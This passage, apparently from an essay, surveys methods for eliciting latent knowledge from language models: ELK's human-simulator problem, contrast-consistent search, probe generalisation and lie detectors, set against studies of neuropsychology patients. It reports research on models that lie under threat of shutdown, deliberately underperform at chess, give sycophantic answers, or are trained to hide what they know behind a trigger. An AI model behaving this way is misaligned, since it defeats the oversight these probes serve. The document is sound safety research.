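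Steering along Dingeto's recognition direction changed some of Gemma's answers, which shows that later layers respond to it. Removing the direction did not show that the model needs it. If removal leaves an answer unchanged, the model may have the same information in another form, or may not normally use that direction.

### A checklist for claims about models

1. Ask the model directly for the same information that the probe is supposed to find. A probe for whether a problem can be solved should be compared with the model's answer to that question, not with its attempt at a solution.
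2. Put the answers and the probe on one scale, use the same items for both, and test the difference with an interval.
3. Look at the output probabilities, adjust the threshold and try a few worked examples before concluding that the information is only in the activations.
4. Measure how much the activations add to everything available without them, including the wording of the question, its difficulty and the model's confidence.
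5. Train the probe on honest answers and test it where the model's answer differs from the truth.
6. Train the same probe on other models' activations, and compare the results on questions where the models differ.
7. Steer along the probe's direction and remove it, with random directions of the same size for comparison. If the behaviour does not change, check whether the intervention reached later layers.

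## When the examiner does not know the answer

Most of these checks require the researcher to already know the right answers to the questions. Researchers who study patients nearly always do. Bauer knew whose face LF was looking at, and the team that tested DB knew which shape it had shown in his blind field.

An examiner could also use such a method without knowing the answer. Suppose Bauer had shown LF a photograph of someone Bauer himself could not identify, and LF's skin had responded most strongly to one of five names. That name would have been a reasonable guess, because LF's skin responses depend on what LF knows rather than on what Bauer knows. This is riskier with a language model. People train models partly by rewarding answers that look right to them, so a model may learn to give the answer people would believe, which is usually but not always the true one.

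### A diamond and two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera would show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out actions whose footage looks good to them. But footage of a safe diamond looks the same as footage from a camera that someone has tampered with. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering, so the information that people need is inside it.

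The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. People can label only the scenes they understand, so they train the reporter on those. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The human simulator works out what someone who saw the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

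| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only scenes like the first two, both reporters make no errors on 10,000 examples, and would make none on a million. Mistakes in the labels can favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 1% of the 10,000 scenes, the human simulator can match all 100 mistakes, while training penalises the direct translator for answering those scenes correctly.

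Christiano and colleagues say nobody has shown that training would not produce the human simulator, but they do not claim that it would. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal once they find one plausible situation in which it fails. A method could fail this standard and still work on most real models.

### Better labels and better simulators

People could label harder scenes if they knew more. In one proposal, a person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits one that the observers never think of. A reporter that simulates an observer gives the wrong answer, but one that simulates someone who checks all hundred flaws gives the right answer. The second reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

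AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than having people and their assistants discover and explain it, so the predictor could still have knowledge that people lack. Each improvement in the labels rules out one human simulator but still allows a better-informed one. Christiano and colleagues also consider letting people adopt the predictor's picture of the world, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", and then people could not use it to label anything.

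Another approach is to reward a property that only the direct translator should have. The direct translator gives different answers for situations that look alike on camera, so one could favour reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for such proposals, gives a simple counterexample in which a reporter varies its answers at random.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses extrapolation instead. During training, the model learns how good its oversight is, across a range of levels. When deployed, it must act as though the evaluator were ideal. This may well improve answers, but an ideal evaluator extrapolated from human ones could still be a very good human simulator.

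### The same ambiguity in a trained model

Jayabahu (2026) produced a small version of this ambiguity in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should tell to an ally, while giving a rival the opposite value. With allies, the true value and the task's prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

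After reward training, a Gemma-2-9B model gave rivals false answers every time. In those conversations, a probe trained on conversations with allies ranked a random 1 above a random 0 only 0.6% of the time, so its ranking was almost completely reversed. A probe trained on labelled conversations with both allies and rivals ranked these pairs correctly 100% of the time. An examiner who had only the first probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

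In two other models, which gave rivals a fixed answer whatever the secret value was, the ally-trained probe ranked the values correctly 82% and 97% of the time. The training labels were equally ambiguous in all three models, so an examiner could not have predicted from the labels whether the probe would rank the values correctly or backwards.

The secret value was written in the prompt, so the successful probe may have found little more than a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. The greater difficulty for eliciting latent knowledge is that Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled cases in which the model answers falsely, and an examiner who cannot tell when the model is wrong has none.

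### Consistency instead of labels

If human labels are the problem, a method that doesn't use them might avoid it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed searching a model's activations for something that behaves like truth, in that it holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The researchers record the activations for both versions. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimises

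loss = average of {[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²}.

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 for both versions gives 1.45.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss at 0.01, so the method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. This requires some known answers, though they outlined a way to choose without any.

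Over ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after adjusting for a bias towards one option. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

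### Whose opinion does the probe find?

What a human would believe is consistent too. Someone who thinks the diamond is on the pedestal does not also think it is gone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

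[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + 0² = 0,

the lowest possible. The proof does not show that a probe trained on real activations would find such a property, so they ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to separate the two words, and accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, the chance level. In another, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

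Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion. A third experiment is harder to explain this way. Its prompt contained examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic and always got companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her answer for the text being tested. Almost half of the consistency probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly avoided the error.

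Probes trained with correct labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations contained information about which answers were correct. Nothing in the consistency method made it select that information over a more prominent feature.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes another method, which looks for a set of labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing when the researchers asked for the better of two poems but secretly preferred any poem that mentioned the sun. It can only find a concept that the model already associates with the task. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. On another task, in which models far outperform people, human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

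Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the prompt was about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also roughly as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic. Combining several methods helped only sometimes.

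### From easy questions to hard ones

The remaining option is to train on questions people can check and hope that the training carries over to questions they can't. Researchers can only simulate this with "uncheckable" questions whose answers they know, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether it worked.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured

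share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is a probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes and the ceiling is one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 79% of the time, between a floor of 53% and a ceiling of 87%, and so recovered about three quarters of the gap. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

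These results are encouraging, since the probes were not trained on any prompts about Bob. But the models had learned to answer the same kinds of question correctly under Alice's name, which may have kept the truth easy to find. The main advantage of consistency probes was supposed to be that they can learn from questions nobody can label, but they recovered just 15% of the gap when trained on all the questions, compared with 54% when trained on Alice's easy ones.

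The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. This rule might have failed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), where probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 but handled negated versions of those facts well only in the middle layers. Between layers 4 and 10 they classified the negated versions backwards, which an examiner who could check only the simple facts would not have detected.

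### Detectors for new kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) looked for lies instead of right answers. They put models in 12 situations that tend to produce lies, such as speaking for a company after a product recall or facing shutdown for playing chess too well. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted what the model said when asked neutrally. They then trained Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied.

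Training raised the detectors' chance of ranking a random lie above a random truthful answer from 60% to 95% for the kinds of lie it included. For new kinds, the chance reached only 70% to 75%, barely better than asking the model without any training. Whether training helped with a new kind of lie seemed to depend on surface resemblance. Training on false claims of being unable to make pictures out of text characters helped the detectors catch deliberately bad chess, since both involve pretending to lack an ability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

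Some of the supposed lies may not have been lies. In one situation, examples in the prompt taught the model to choose answers marked with a star, and it later justified a wrong choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to tell that the star influenced its choice, which would make its explanation a confabulation. A model playing a company's spokesman may also hold different beliefs while in the role. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. In these studies, the examiner knows the facts but not what the model believes, and a lie detector needs labels for both.

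In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to lie for earlier studies often could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 models to lie while revealing their beliefs in their written reasoning. They also tested four kinds of lie detector, two of them probes, on 31 models that had been told to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models in that group but transferred poorly to the 13 trained to lie.

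Other recent probes show the same weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a probe ranked a deceptive response above a truthful one in the same situation 90% to 100% of the time when an instruction had prompted the deception, but only 53% to 72% of the time when the model deceived without being told to. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well among five kinds of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the other kinds in base models than in chat models, so post-training seems to have separated sycophancy from the rest. This is worrying because sycophantic lies resemble the answers of a human simulator more than any other lies in these studies do.

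When Dingeto fitted the recognition direction on one set of questions and used it on another, accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging, but cites work in which training on several varied datasets improved it. Probes seem to transfer better to a new subject than to a new reason for the false answer. In the vault, the reason would be that people cannot tell the answer is false, and no set of examples that people can check and label correctly includes such a case.

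Canavan and colleagues add that a failure of this kind can stay hidden. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and used it to rank computer commands as safe or malicious. It ranked them correctly 87% of the time in a large Llama model but 67% in a small one. Nobody could have told the good probe from the poor one without testing them on commands already known to be malicious.

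### How patients and models differ as subjects

Experimenters can do things with models that they could never do with patients. Xia and colleagues asked for each word 21 times, and no attempt could affect the next. A patient would remember earlier attempts and get tired. Dingeto could compare a model with a copy from before it was trained to conceal, whereas examiners rarely have recordings of a patient's brain from before the injury. Researchers can also plant a secret in a model and then look for it, as they did with the Taboo model.

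Exact copies can also expose measurement errors. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different system prompts. Probes trained separately for each prompt ranked the truth correctly 8% to 100% of the time in conversations with rivals, so the prompts seemed to have a large effect. But a single probe, trained on another prompt and left unchanged, ranked it correctly 87.5% to 100% of the time. Researchers comparing two patients cannot use this method to tell differences between the patients from errors in the measurement, because they have no second copy of either brain.

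These advantages help least when the examiner does not know the answer. A researcher who plants a secret in a model already knows it, so finding it does not show that the method works on knowledge no human has. Changing a model can also hide what it knows from the examiner. Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition of right answers, and the probe's accuracy fell to its level on questions the model did not know. The model still answered 71% of questions correctly when given its trigger.

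Patients have other advantages as subjects. They usually try to answer, apart from those who exaggerate their symptoms. Healthy people also provide a standard for comparison, as FE's wife did for the family photographs. Comparing a model with other models can show what is typical, but no model is known to report everything it represents.

Patients also learned to describe the world long before anyone tested them. A patient may want to please an examiner, but LF had not been rewarded over thousands of rounds of training for naming the person the examiner believed was in the picture. A model may have been trained in much this way on many of the subjects an examiner would ask about.

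Some questions in patient research have answers that nobody can check, such as whether GY has a faint experience of the targets he denies seeing. This is partly why the dispute about blindsight has lasted so long. The same problem would arise in practice with a patient who answers yes-or-no questions by mental imagery. The examiner can start with questions that the family can confirm, such as whether he has a brother, and then ask whether he is in pain. Trusting his answer about pain means extending the method to a question that nobody else can check. This is reasonable because the patient learned the word "pain" as other people did and has not been rewarded for giving the answers his doctors expected. With a model, correct answers to the checkable questions would be weaker grounds for trusting the others, because a human simulator would get them right too.
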